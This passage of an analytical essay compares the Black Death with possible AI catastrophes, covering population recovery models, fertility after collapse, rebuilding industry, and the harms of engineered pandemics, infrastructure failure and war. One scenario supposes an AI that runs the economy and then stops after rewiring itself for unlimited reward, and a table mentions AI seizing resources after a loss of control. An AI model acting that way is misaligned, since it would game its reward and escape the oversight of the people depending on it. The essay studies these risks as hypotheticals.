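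The third model, which Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed in the late 1980s, is the standard tool for studying how economic conditions affect births today. Parents in the Barro-Becker model care about what they consume, how many children they have and how well those children will live, and each child takes both money and time to raise. A pure population shock has two opposite effects on births. Survivors are wealthier and can afford more children, which economists call the income effect. The substitution effect lowers births, because scarce labour raises wages, so an hour spent with a child costs more in lost pay, and some people work more and have fewer children.

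If 35 per cent of people die and all the buildings and machines survive, each remaining worker has 54 per cent more buildings and machines to work with. Alexandrie and Eden assume that a third of output goes to the owners of capital, which implies that wages rise by about 15 per cent, because 1.54^(1/3) = 1.15. They also assume that each child takes up 16 per cent of a parent's working time, so the wages a parent gives up to raise each child also rise by about 15 per cent.

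The Barro-Becker model has no fixed resource, since people can always build more factories, so the population does not tend towards a particular size. Survivors start with more capital per person, but this advantage fades. If buildings and machines wear out at 5 per cent a year, about 72 per cent of what the survivors inherit is gone after 25 years. When capital per person returns to normal, wages and births do too, and the population stays at whatever size it has reached. Medieval survivors kept their advantage for as long as the population stayed low, because it came from having more land per person, and land does not wear out.

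Alexandrie and Eden put numbers into the model. After a loss of less than about 13 per cent of the population, the income effect is stronger and numbers partly recover. After a larger loss, the substitution effect is stronger and the long-run loss is larger than the original one. The amplification is greatest when about 35 per cent die. The long-run loss is then a little under 2.4 times the original, which leaves the population more than 80 per cent below its old size. The Black Death killed roughly 40 per cent of Europeans, which is close to the loss that is amplified most.

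It would be a mistake to treat this calculation as a forecast. For a 35 per cent loss to grow to more than 80 per cent, the survivors' descendants would have to dwindle to about a quarter of the survivors' number. That would happen if, for example, births ran at half the replacement rate for two generations, after a wage rise that starts at about 15 per cent. South Korea's birth rate has fallen that low, but only after its people had become many times richer. The calculation also assumes that the population was stable before the disaster, and the world's population is not stable now. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that amplification could happen, and warn against reading more into the numbers.

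### Disasters that destroy everything in proportion

Their result for all-factor shocks doesn't depend on these numbers. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all buildings and machines, survivors would have as much capital per person as before. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that half as many workers with half as many machines produce half as much. Wages and wealth per person would therefore stay the same. In the Barro-Becker model, parents respond to their own wages and wealth, not to the size of the population, so they have as many children as before and the population remains at half its old size. The same happens if norms determine family size.

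In the Malthusian model, whether a population grows back depends on its natural resources. If a war killed half the population but left all the farmland usable, each survivor would have twice as much land and the population would return to its old size. If the war also ruined half the farmland for good, the population would settle at half its old size. Alexandrie states this condition in a summary of the chapter for an online forum.

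| Model | What determines births | After a pure population shock | After an all-factor shock that includes natural resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Income, which natural resources limit | Population returns to its old size | Population stays proportionally lower |
| Social norms | The family size people think of as normal | Population stays proportionally lower | Population stays proportionally lower |
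| Barro-Becker | Wealth, and the cost of children in money and time | Partial recovery from a loss below about 13%, a larger long-run loss above it | Population stays proportionally lower |

The assumption of constant returns probably makes the aftermath look too comfortable. Geruso and Spears review three reasons why a smaller economy tends to be poorer per person. People specialise less when there are fewer of them (the Smithian view). A smaller population produces fewer new ideas, and an idea such as Pythagoras's theorem stays just as useful however many people use it. Some costs are the same for a small society as for a large one. If ten billion people had to deflect an asteroid, a tax of 0.1 per cent would raise more than a tax of 50 per cent on ten million equally rich people. Even a pure population shock might therefore fail to make modern survivors richer. Land also makes up a much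 smaller part of a modern economy than of a medieval one, and the trade that would suffer makes up a much larger part.

### The ratio of long-run to short-run loss

Alexandrie and Eden use these models to compare disasters by what they cost in the long run. They divide the share of all present and future lives that a disaster would cost by the share of present lives. If U stands for present lives and W for present and future lives together, each relative to a world without the disaster, the ratio for disaster *i* is:

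(Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀)

Extinction eliminates all present and future lives, so its ratio is 1. If a plague killed 40 per cent of people and the population recovered within three centuries, the loss would be a tiny share of all future lives for a species that lasted a million years, and the ratio would be close to 0. The ratio is always below 1 when the population recovers. If the population stayed 40 per cent lower for as long as people existed, the ratio would be 1, and if the loss grew over time, it would be higher.

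A donor can use the ratio to find where money does the most good under one strong assumption, that governments care only about people alive now and spend their safety budget efficiently. Such governments would move money to whichever risk offered the most present lives saved per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each risk saved the same number. A donor who cares equally about every generation would then need to compare only how many future lives go with each present life saved.

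On that reasoning, preventing extinction deserves special priority over preventing smaller pure population shocks only if the Malthusian model is right. Even then, protecting farmland from permanent ruin is a rival priority, because when natural resources limit the population, it also raises the number of people who will ever live with a ratio of 1.

Alexandrie and Eden use a deliberately odd example to show how much depends on whether a population increase is permanent. Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000 more, so spending $100 on this package saves about 0.0022 of a life. If the tiny proportional increase in population lasted for ever, and if 10²⁴ people would otherwise live in the future, the $100 would add 275 billion lives, about a thousand times an earlier estimate for preventing pandemics. They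 don't take the figure literally, and nobody should, because a model of how today's parents weigh wages against children can't predict births a million years from now.

Two objections from 2026 concern the ratio, not the population models, and neither gives any reason to expect a population to recover. The more important one is that safety spending is not divided by size of disaster. Money for pandemic preparedness reduces the chance of a mild epidemic, a catastrophic one and one that kills everybody, so governments cannot balance their spending disaster by disaster as the derivation requires. Each policy then has a blended ratio, which brings the policies closer together without showing which is better. The other objection is to a side remark that earlier writers had found preventing extinction much more cost-effective than speeding up the settlement of space, because those writers mostly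 assumed, rather than estimated, how much a given sum would achieve.

### Decline without a catastrophe

If norms set family size, regrowth would depend mostly on the norms at the time of the disaster. Geruso and Spears calculated what would happen if fertility everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the one before, and annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

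A catastrophe would start this decline from a lower point. If it killed 90 per cent of people at every age and the survivors had children at today's rate, births would immediately drop to about 14 million a year. In the scenario without a catastrophe, births would not fall that low until between 2345 and 2445.

Geruso and Spears argue that no known force would make fertility settle near two, as many people expect. Couples can choose to have two children, but nobody chooses the average for a whole population. They found that lifetime fertility has not risen back above 2 in any of the 27 countries with good records where it has fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950. Japan has been below replacement for about fifty years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick agree that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1", and Weil (2024) takes a similar view in *Replacement Fertility is Neither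 Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*.

The record of 27 countries is less decisive than it appears, because it starts with women born in 1950 and so leaves out the mothers of the baby boom. During the boom, fertility rose well above replacement in several countries where it had been near or below it in the 1930s. That rise followed a depression and a world war, and came during growing prosperity. It was also temporary, and happened before modern contraception was widely available. Geruso and Spears do not treat continued decline as certain either, and cite a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

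### Whether small families would outlast a collapse

All these figures come from societies that still had hospitals, pensions and pharmacies. Stan Pinsent, a researcher at the charity-evaluation group CEARCH, considered what would happen without them in *Population After a Catastrophe* (2023). He argues that habits of low fertility are "sticky". In developing countries, fertility usually starts to fall only many years after death rates do, because customs change slowly. He expects customs to change just as slowly in the other direction, so a young woman in a rich country who wants one or two children would not suddenly want five because the economy had collapsed.

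He illustrates how much would have to change by supposing that a catastrophe leaves 1 billion people. If every woman had four children who lived to adulthood, the population would double each generation and reach 8 billion after three. The world had 1 billion people around 1800 and took more than two centuries to reach 8 billion, even with the largest population boom in history.

At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, the same recovery would take about 2,000 years. Those rates are low partly because the period includes the Black Death. At 0.7 per cent a year, the rate at which England's population grew between the Great Famine and the plague, it would take about 300 years.

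Pinsent thinks that survivors who rebuilt industry immediately would have a brief boom in births, but that fertility would return to today's level in much less than two centuries. The population would then peak well below the 10 billion or so that the UN projects and start to fall again. A world of two or three billion people could still be rich and free, so this is not a collapse. The danger comes later, because a population that starts to shrink from a lower peak has less time, and fewer scientists, to find a way to stop the decline.

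One reply is that a collapse would remove many of the reasons for small families. Couples would lose reliable contraception. Old people without pensions would depend on their children, who could work on a farm from an early age and would need less schooling. Pinsent accepts that births would rise, but expects the rise to be moderate and short if supplies of contraceptives resumed quickly. French history partly supports him, because couples there were having smaller families in the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. Without medicine, more children would also die before having children of their own.

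The argument that low fertility tends to persist is weaker for the survivors' grandchildren, who would have grown up on farms and might think a family of five was normal. No society that had completed the demographic transition has lost a large share of its people, so the question is open. China's famine around 1960 is a poor substitute, because Chinese families were still large and the famine killed only a few per cent of the population. Births dropped during the famine and jumped afterwards, but fertility then fell from 5.7 births per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1980.

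### High-fertility groups and scarce land

Some groups have large families even in rich countries, and over time they should make up a growing share of the population. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, number about 380,000. If a group of that size doubled every 25 years, it would reach 8 billion in about 360 years, not much longer than England took to recover from the plague.

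Geruso and Spears doubt that this would happen. The group's fertility would have to stay above replacement, and most of its children would have to remain in the group as adults. They find that large families are becoming smaller nearly everywhere. When they divided India's population into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, fertility was falling in all of them. Children also often leave their parents' way of life. They cite an estimate that where fertility is below 3, differences between groups raise the average by only about 4 per cent. Mormons in the United States once had very large families, but in a 2011 survey they reported an average of 2.6 children, compared with 1.8 for the general population.

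Over hundreds of generations, though, selection for large families seems unlikely to fail completely. Humanity might die out first, but this is a strong objection only if selection is extremely slow. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent a century, humanity would have only about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 100,000 years, but a 93 per cent chance of surviving seven centuries. One simulation that Geruso and Spears cite suggests that a very fertile group would need around seven centuries to make a major difference to world population.

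Selection is therefore a good reason to think that a modern population could eventually recover, but not that it would do so quickly. Pinsent thinks high-fertility groups are more likely to take over after a catastrophe, when there are fewer people and survivors are looking for new communities to join. He also notes that today's most fertile groups are mostly religious and have strict ideas about the role of women. The population could therefore recover in a society that most people today would not want to live in. Governments might try to raise births by force instead, but Geruso and Spears argue that such policies have done terrible harm without changing fertility much.

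Malthusian limits could also return. Alexandrie and Eden mention that this might happen in the distant future through selection for large families, or through AI-driven growth that runs into limits on energy or land. A collapse could bring the limits back much sooner if survivors lost modern industry and went back to farming by hand, because land and food would again determine how many people could live. Every known pre-industrial society had high fertility, and Pinsent expects high fertility to keep humanity from dwindling to nothing.

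But the feedback would restore the population only to the number that such farming could feed. The world's population was about 1 billion in 1800, when industry had barely begun to spread. If 80 million survivors had only the tools of that time, their population might grow to about 1 billion over several centuries and then stop growing. To reach 8 billion, they would have to recover the fertilisers, machines and power supplies that feed people today.

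## Whether survivors could rebuild industry and knowledge

The argument's sixth premise is that survivors could rebuild the industry on which today's food supply depends. Nobody in fourteenth-century Europe had to do anything like this. About nine people in ten lived in the countryside, and most survivors could continue their previous work.

### Why a modern economy is harder to restart

Suppose a medieval district has ten smiths, any of whom can do the district's work. If each has a 40 per cent chance of dying, the chance that all ten die is about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a modern factory needs ten specialists, none of whom can do another's job. At the same death rate, the chance that all ten survive is 0.6 per cent. The factory will almost certainly stop, even if most of its staff survive.

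A hundred such factories would have about sixty of each specialist left between them, enough to run sixty factories. But the specialists would have to find one another and move, and they would need food in the meantime. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a US congressional study available on Atomic Archive, predicts that the most serious problems would be organisational ones like these. People won't leave home to work if their houses might be looted, and they need a better form of payment than barter.

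In the study, recovery depends on whether survivors can make as much as they use before their stocks run out. If they can't, consumption falls to what they can make, which lowers production again, and the spiral might end in "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". According to the same study, a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, so population alone need not determine whether the economy recovers.

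Food would be the survivors' most urgent problem. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that losing industrial inputs such as artificial fertiliser, pesticides and tractor fuel would cut farm output by about half. If half the population had also died, the remaining output might be enough, but only if people could work the fields by hand and get the harvest to those who needed it.

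Stored food would give survivors some time. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025), the United States holds enough food in September, when stocks are lowest, to feed everyone for 21 to 22 months if it is strictly rationed and no crops go to animals or biofuel. Half as many people could live on it for twice as long. Richards also finds that the country could probably survive without crops by growing edible bacteria on natural gas, but only if modern industry stayed intact.

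### Whether anyone would survive a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked whether humanity would die out if the systems that supply food, water and power failed everywhere for more than six months. She considered three disasters of increasing severity. She drew on books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts, and calls the work a first step.

The mildest disaster resembles the Black Death in that half of humanity dies but buildings, power lines and the climate stay as they were. Rodriguez doubts that every critical system would then fail, since 4 billion people would be left to run them, and most of the experts she consulted agreed. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, think collapse would be likely at this death toll or a lower one. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists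 expect the world economy to fail once 40 per cent of people have died or stopped working, a share close to the plague's death rate. She could not find a written source for this claim.

If the systems did fail, Rodriguez expects several billion people to live for a while on shop stocks and stored food. Hoarding and fighting would follow, and the remaining supplies would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. After that, several tens of millions would survive indefinitely by subsistence farming, hunting and gathering. On these figures, roughly 99 per cent of the pandemic's survivors would die in its aftermath. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recoverability adds information missing from a death toll. Here, the same pandemic death toll could leave either 4 billion people with working power stations or tens of millions without them.

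Her middle case is a nuclear war that kills 90 per cent of people, wrecks much of the infrastructure and cools the climate for up to a decade. Of the 800 million people left, she expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions to survive on leftover supplies until they can grow or catch enough food. She thinks extinction is very unlikely, mainly because survivors would live in scattered groups, and a population of 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to start again.

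Rodriguez calculates the chance of extinction if only 8 million people survived, living in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 would do so is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that a group that large would be so likely to die out. The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', which is reasonable for local droughts or outbreaks but not for a single cause that threatens every group at once. In that case, having many groups offers much less protection. Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

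### How long rebuilding might take

In a second analysis, Rodriguez asked how long it would take to regain technological civilisation if the survivors' descendants had lost farming as well as industry. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

Farming is the easier step. People in several regions developed it independently once the climate settled after the last glacial period, so she expects it to return within years if the climate is suitable. Industrialisation has happened only once. She assumes it has the same chance of starting in any given year. Her best guess is that if history were re-run many times, half of the runs would industrialise as early as ours did, and the average wait after farming begins would be 10,000 years. In her pessimistic version, only a tenth would, and the average wait would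 be 90,000 years.

Survivors would not be starting with nothing, so she then estimates how much faster they would go.

| What would differ the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
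| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of them multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the average waits by these speed-ups gives 100 to 3,700 years as her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. The largest speed-up, from surviving institutions, is the one she calls "very speculative". Without it, her best guess would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. All these ranges are for the *average* wait, and under her model the actual wait has a 5 per cent chance of being more than three times the average.

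Rodriguez puts the odds that humanity would regain technological civilisation at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Her figures fit a race between two random events, industrialisation and extinction. If R is the average wait for the first and E for the second, then

chance of recovery = E / (E + R)

She uses 870,000 years for E, because the genus *Homo* has survived long enough to suggest that the danger from natural hazards is lower than that figure implies. If R is about 30,000 years, the chance is 97 per cent. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* supports only a weaker limit of 14,000 years. Using that limit for E, her pessimistic case gives a chance of between 32 and 93 per cent.

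Both values count only natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Survivors might also face leftover weapons, a climate damaged by humans, or a dangerous AI rebuilt by their descendants. If all hazards together carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, E would be 10,000 years. The chance of recovery would then be 73 per cent for a wait of 3,700 years and 23 per cent for a wait of 33,000 years. Rodriguez's confidence therefore depends on the assumption that people would be fairly safe for thousands of years. By the time she published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

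Other researchers' estimates differ even more widely. Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent and others at 10 per cent, and that there is very little information on the subject.

### Coal, ore and heat

Industrial societies have already dug up much of the fuel and ore that was easiest to reach. In a 2022 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dartnell said he thought survivors would struggle to find oil, but that plenty of coal lies close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. So getting coal would be less of an obstacle than people often suppose, at least for survivors who live near it and if the collapse comes soon. It could become a serious obstacle after another century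 or two of mining.

Without coal, the main difficulty would be producing enough heat. Survivors could build windmills and waterwheels with fairly simple tools and use them to turn generators. But Dartnell argued in a 2015 essay, quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), that wind and water can't easily replace coal in making iron, cement and glass. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Survivors couldn't make solar panels until they had an advanced industry, because the panels need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips.

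Charcoal burns hot enough to make steel, and Dartnell points out that steelmakers in Brazil use it now. After mass deaths, forest would soon spread over abandoned farmland, so wood would be plentiful at first. As the population grew, people would need that land for food again, and fuel would become more expensive, as it did in Elizabethan England. Charcoal could restart industry, but it might not support a large industrial population.

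Renewable electricity has a problem of scale. Rodriguez describes a trial in which researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average American about 90,000. A converted windmill would therefore support about one European at today's level of consumption, though a society could industrialise on far less than that.

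Metal ores are less of a worry, because mining moves metal without destroying it. Dartnell expects survivors to treat the rusted steel of a fallen skyscraper as a very rich ore, even a thousand years later. Sulphur, which chemists need to make sulphuric acid and hence many fertilisers, would be harder to get than it was the first time. People have used up most of the easily reached volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, using more difficult chemistry.

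A reader of Rodriguez's post suggested that if fuel and minerals cost more than they did the first time, output might never grow faster than the population. People would then remain in a Malthusian economy, which is more worrying than a delay. England escaped because productivity began to outpace population after 1600, and nobody knows how much more expensive energy would have had to be to prevent that.

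### Skills that live in practice

Few survivors would know how to make what they used every day. While writing his book, Dartnell found it hard not to assume that something sold for 99p in a supermarket must be easy to make. Much of the missing knowledge would be in books. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. Some 80,000 of them are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably not touch, where paper might last for centuries.

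Libraries are a poor guide for beginners. Dartnell says that library books describe how engineers do something now and leave out the simpler steps that someone starting from scratch would need. Reading also can't fully replace practice. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) applies the philosophical distinction between knowing *that* something is a bicycle and knowing *how* to ride one. A surgeon or welder learns mostly by working beside someone who can already do the job, so if all the practitioners die, their successors have to work out the skill again from the manual.

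Small populations are especially likely to lose skills of this sort. Most pupils become slightly less skilled than their teacher. In a large population a few surpass the teacher, and the next generation can learn from them, but a small population may go several generations without such a pupil. Researchers call the resulting decline the Tasmanian effect. Rodriguez mentions islanders in the Vanuatu archipelago who lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. Builders largely stopped making concrete after the Roman period and did not fully recover the skill until 1824, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing.

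How much knowledge would disappear depends on the death toll. Rodriguez estimates that many people with doctorates in chemistry would survive a 99 per cent loss, and that whole occupations would start to disappear only at around 99.99 per cent. Counting surviving experts probably understates the problem, because no single person knows how to run a power grid. Survivors would need a team with the right mix of skills, in the same place and with working equipment.

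Surviving machines would help with this, because survivors could use them as models and sometimes as tools. The first accurate metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to develop, but a survivor who finds a long, precise screw in an abandoned workshop can use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. However, they lived in a working economy and did not have to grow their own food.

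### Whether industry was a lucky accident

Historians disagree about why the Industrial Revolution happened in eighteenth-century Britain. Some think growing markets were enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised much earlier. Song craftsmen had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled after the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention.

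Britain's industrial revolution is a single case, and it can't show whether industrialisation was likely or lucky, because history would look the same either way. The absence of a second industrial revolution doesn't prove that the first was rare, because by 1800 ships carried ideas around the world quickly enough for everyone else to copy it. The same problem applies to the scientific revolution. In Rodriguez's estimates, this uncertainty accounts for the difference between an average of 10,000 years and one of 90,000.

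A smaller population produces fewer new ideas, so a farming society can also get stuck, as Rodriguez describes. A village that grows only just enough to eat won't risk part of its harvest on an untried method, so it never produces the surplus that would let it experiment. How long a society stayed small would depend on its birth rate, which might remain low even after a collapse.

The best reply is that survivors would be copying rather than inventing. Someone who knows that germs cause disease, or that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire makes electricity, can skip centuries of trial and error. Another reader of Rodriguez's post suggested that poor countries that caught up with rich ones are a better comparison than early humans. That is fair, but those countries could buy machines and hire engineers from a working industrial world, much as Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan.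 Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such outside help.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Blanco and her co-authors simulated ten imagined futures for civilisation over 1,000 years. Each begins with a stock of resources, which society uses up at a fixed rate. When the stock runs out, or a random disaster strikes, society collapses and lies dormant for some decades. It then regains a fixed fraction of its original resources and starts again. The researchers measured the share of time society was active in each future.

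In the future called Living with the Land, society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for a century, then recovers 10 per cent of its original stock, or 60 units, which lasts 24 years before the next collapse. Over 1,000 years of this cycle, it is active for about 380. If it recovered 80 per cent instead, each later active period would last 192 years and society would be active for about 700. Two of the other futures never collapse, because the researchers set both their resource use and their risk of disaster to zero.

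In the futures that collapse, the rate of depletion and the recovered fraction usually matter most. The simulation helps show how the two interact, since a society that recovers few resources soon collapses again. But it doesn't provide evidence about probabilities, because the researchers chose the values for how far societies fall and how well they recover to suit each story, and say that these are "not based on empirical observation". The model counts a society as active whenever it has any resources left, however little technology it has kept, and every collapsed society restarts after its dormant period. The simulation therefore assumes that people could rebuild.

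### What the plague can tell us about rebuilding

Ord cites the Black Death as a reason to think that societies are robust, and it is relevant to Rodriguez's mildest case, where half of humanity dies and everything else survives. If power, water and food systems kept working, survivors would, much like medieval Europeans, have to reorganise a great deal but reinvent little.

Egypt's canals and dikes decayed after the plague because there were too few workers to maintain them. This is a closer parallel than Europe's recovery to how modern systems such as power grids might fail. But the Egyptians still knew how to dredge a canal. A modern society that lost its power grid might also, within months or years, lose the people who understood it.

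No society that the plague struck had to recover an industry it had lost, so the sixth premise has to rest on other evidence. Some historians think the plague helped cause the Industrial Revolution by making labour expensive enough to be worth replacing with machines. But Gregory Clark finds that the gains from the plague faded within a century, and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects that other European countries had the plague and did not industrialise first. Even if the historians are right, Europe built its first industrial society about four centuries after the plague, from tools and skills that had never disappeared.

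## What different AI catastrophes would destroy

After 1348, Europeans rebuilt with the fields, tools and skills they already had. The argument's seventh premise is that an AI catastrophe would leave its survivors something similar. No AI system has ever caused mass deaths, so the evidence consists of scenarios, economic models and forecasts. The events that people call AI catastrophes differ widely in what they would leave behind.

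The table sorts the main AI catastrophes by their likely effects. Every row after the first describes a typical imagined case, and a real event could combine several.

| Event | People | Buildings and machines | Knowledge and skills | Land and natural resources | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague, 1347–52 | About 40% of Europeans died | Intact | Intact, since most crafts kept some practitioners | Intact | Kept working after early disorder |
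| Pandemic made with AI help | Anything from a small share to most | Intact at first, then decay without staff | Books intact, teams of specialists broken up | Intact | Under strain from deaths and absence |
| Failure or sabotage of power, finance and communications | Few deaths at first, more as supplies run out | Mostly intact but unusable | Intact, though digital records are out of reach | Intact | Unable to communicate or pay people |
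| War worsened by AI | Very few to most, depending on the weapons | Heavy losses, especially in cities | Losses where universities and industry burn | Fallout and cooling after a nuclear war | Broken, or devoted to fighting |
| Sudden loss of AI that runs the economy | Few deaths at first, more as production fails | Intact, but few people can operate them | Practical skills already lost | Mostly intact | Unable to work without the AI |
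| Loss of control to AI | From no deaths to extinction | Possibly growing, but outside human control | May survive without the power to use it | The AI may take or use them up | May exist in name only |

### A pandemic made with AI help

The pandemic comes closest to a pure population shock, because it would kill people but leave farmland, roads, power stations and libraries untouched. AI would contribute by giving somebody abilities they lacked. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that measuring this help requires comparing similar people with and without AI, and that good answers to biology questions do not show that a person could succeed in a laboratory.

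Forecasters think an engineered pandemic would most likely kill a much smaller share of people than the plague did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated such risks with "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the median specialist gave a 10.25 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 0.8 per cent chance that one would kill more than 10 per cent. These figures cover all engineered pathogens, whether or not AI was involved.

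Even if a pandemic killed 40 per cent of people today, it would affect survivors differently from the Black Death, because regions now depend on one another. In 1348 farmers near lightly hit Milan could go on growing food whatever happened in Venice. Suppose that three modern regions of equal size lose 15, 40 and 60 per cent of their people. One makes fuel, one fertiliser and one machinery, and none can produce anything without all three. Total output falls to the level of the worst-hit region, 40 per cent of normal. About 62 per cent of people are still alive, so output per survivor is about a third lower than before. If each region had needed only its own land and tools, output per survivor would have risen.

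Real economies have stockpiles and substitutes, and managers would move workers to the plants that needed them most, so the fall would be smaller and would shrink with time. Doctors would also know how the disease spread, which nobody did in 1348, and might develop a vaccine. But illness and fear would keep many living workers at home, so in the worst months the economy would have fewer workers than the death toll implies.

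Greater use of AI could let power stations and farms operate with few staff, and so keep running through a pandemic with little loss. But it could also remove the scarcity of workers that raised English wages after the plague. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner expect that once AI can do every job, people will find work only where they cost less than a machine. If employers could replace the dead with machines, mass death would not raise wages, and only people who own machines or land would gain.

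### When the machines stop first

The plague killed people first, and Egypt's canals then silted up because too few labourers remained to maintain them. A failure of power, payments and communications would reverse this order. On the first day everyone would still be alive, and the land, buildings and machines would be mostly undamaged. But pumps would stop delivering water, refrigerators would warm up and lorries would be unable to refuel. People would start to die when water, medicine and food ran out.

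Income per person therefore falls instead of rising. In the simple Malthusian model with *a* = 0.5, if everyone survives but half of the land and equipment becomes unusable, income per person drops by 29 per cent, because 0.5^0.5 = 0.71. If the failure lasts until half the population has died, each survivor has as much usable land and equipment as each person had before the failure. This is an all-factor shock, so nothing in the model then pushes the population back up.

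If engineers then restored the power, each survivor would have twice as much working equipment as before, and the aftermath would look more like the plague's. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can finish the repairs before stocks run out. Sienicki and Sienicki give several reasons why they might not. One weakness could disable many services at once, for example if they all relied on the same AI model. A failure in one service could also bring down others that depend on it. Engineers who cannot communicate take longer to repair the communications network, which delays every other repair. A society can therefore keep its equipment and experts but be unable to bring them together. Having several backup systems also helps less if they all depend on the same network.

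The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June of that year. The median AI expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The threshold is low enough to include a blackout that killed 50 people, which any modern country could recover from.

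### War worsened by AI

AI could make a war more likely without starting it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how automated analysis might leave leaders less time to check a warning, so that they mistake an error for an attack. Whatever part AI played, the damage would depend mostly on the weapons, so research on nuclear war is a better guide to this case than the plague.

A large nuclear war comes closest to an all-factor shock, since it would kill people, wreck cities and damage farmland through fallout and years of cold. It could be worse than a proportional loss because bombs aimed at cities would destroy refineries, hospitals and universities along with the people who run them, leaving many surviving farmers with land but no fuel or fertiliser. A conventional war could have nearly the opposite effect of the plague. The bombing of Hamburg, for example, left too many people for the remaining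 houses.

### When people depend on an AI that stops

Growiec and Prettner describe a catastrophe with no medieval counterpart. In their scenario, transformative AI has been running the economy for some time. They define this as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. People no longer understand the technology, and new kinds of factories and computers that only the AI can operate or maintain have replaced the older machines.

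Then the AI stops working. It might have altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful, or it might have switched itself off because it predicted a future that it rated as worse than nothing. People would have to rebuild machines by their own labour and recover what technology they could, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict.

The economic model behind the scenario helps explain why the collapse could be so deep. Production needs hardware, meaning anything that does physical work, and software, meaning the information that directs it. Neither is much use without the other. Human thinking and AI both supply software, and once transformative AI arrives, either can replace the other. Suppose AI supplies 99 per cent of the software, and hardware and software work only in fixed proportions. When the AI stops, output falls by 99 per cent, even though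 nobody has died and no machine has broken.

Each person would then have far more machinery than anyone had before AI. Unlike the plague's survivors, they would not become rich from it, because nobody would know how to direct the robots. A ploughman who inherited a dead neighbour's ox could yoke it the next morning. Even before the catastrophe, people would have lost the skills to do the work themselves. If an economy had handed a job to AI forty years earlier, the youngest people who had ever done it would be about sixty.

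Growiec and Prettner say only that the AI stopping "may or may not be an existential threat", depending on the state of the world at the time. An AI that failed before people depended on it would not cause such harm. Growiec and Prettner's scenario is also extreme, because it assumes that people have lost both their old machines and the ability to use them.

Milder versions need nothing so advanced. Sienicki and Sienicki consider organisations that could legally and physically switch off an AI system but have no workable alternative to it, so switching it off would interrupt medical care or deliveries. Such organisations can reduce the danger by keeping trained staff, independent backups and rehearsed changeover procedures. An economy whose organisations had taken these precautions might suffer only a deep recession if its AI failed.

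### Loss of control

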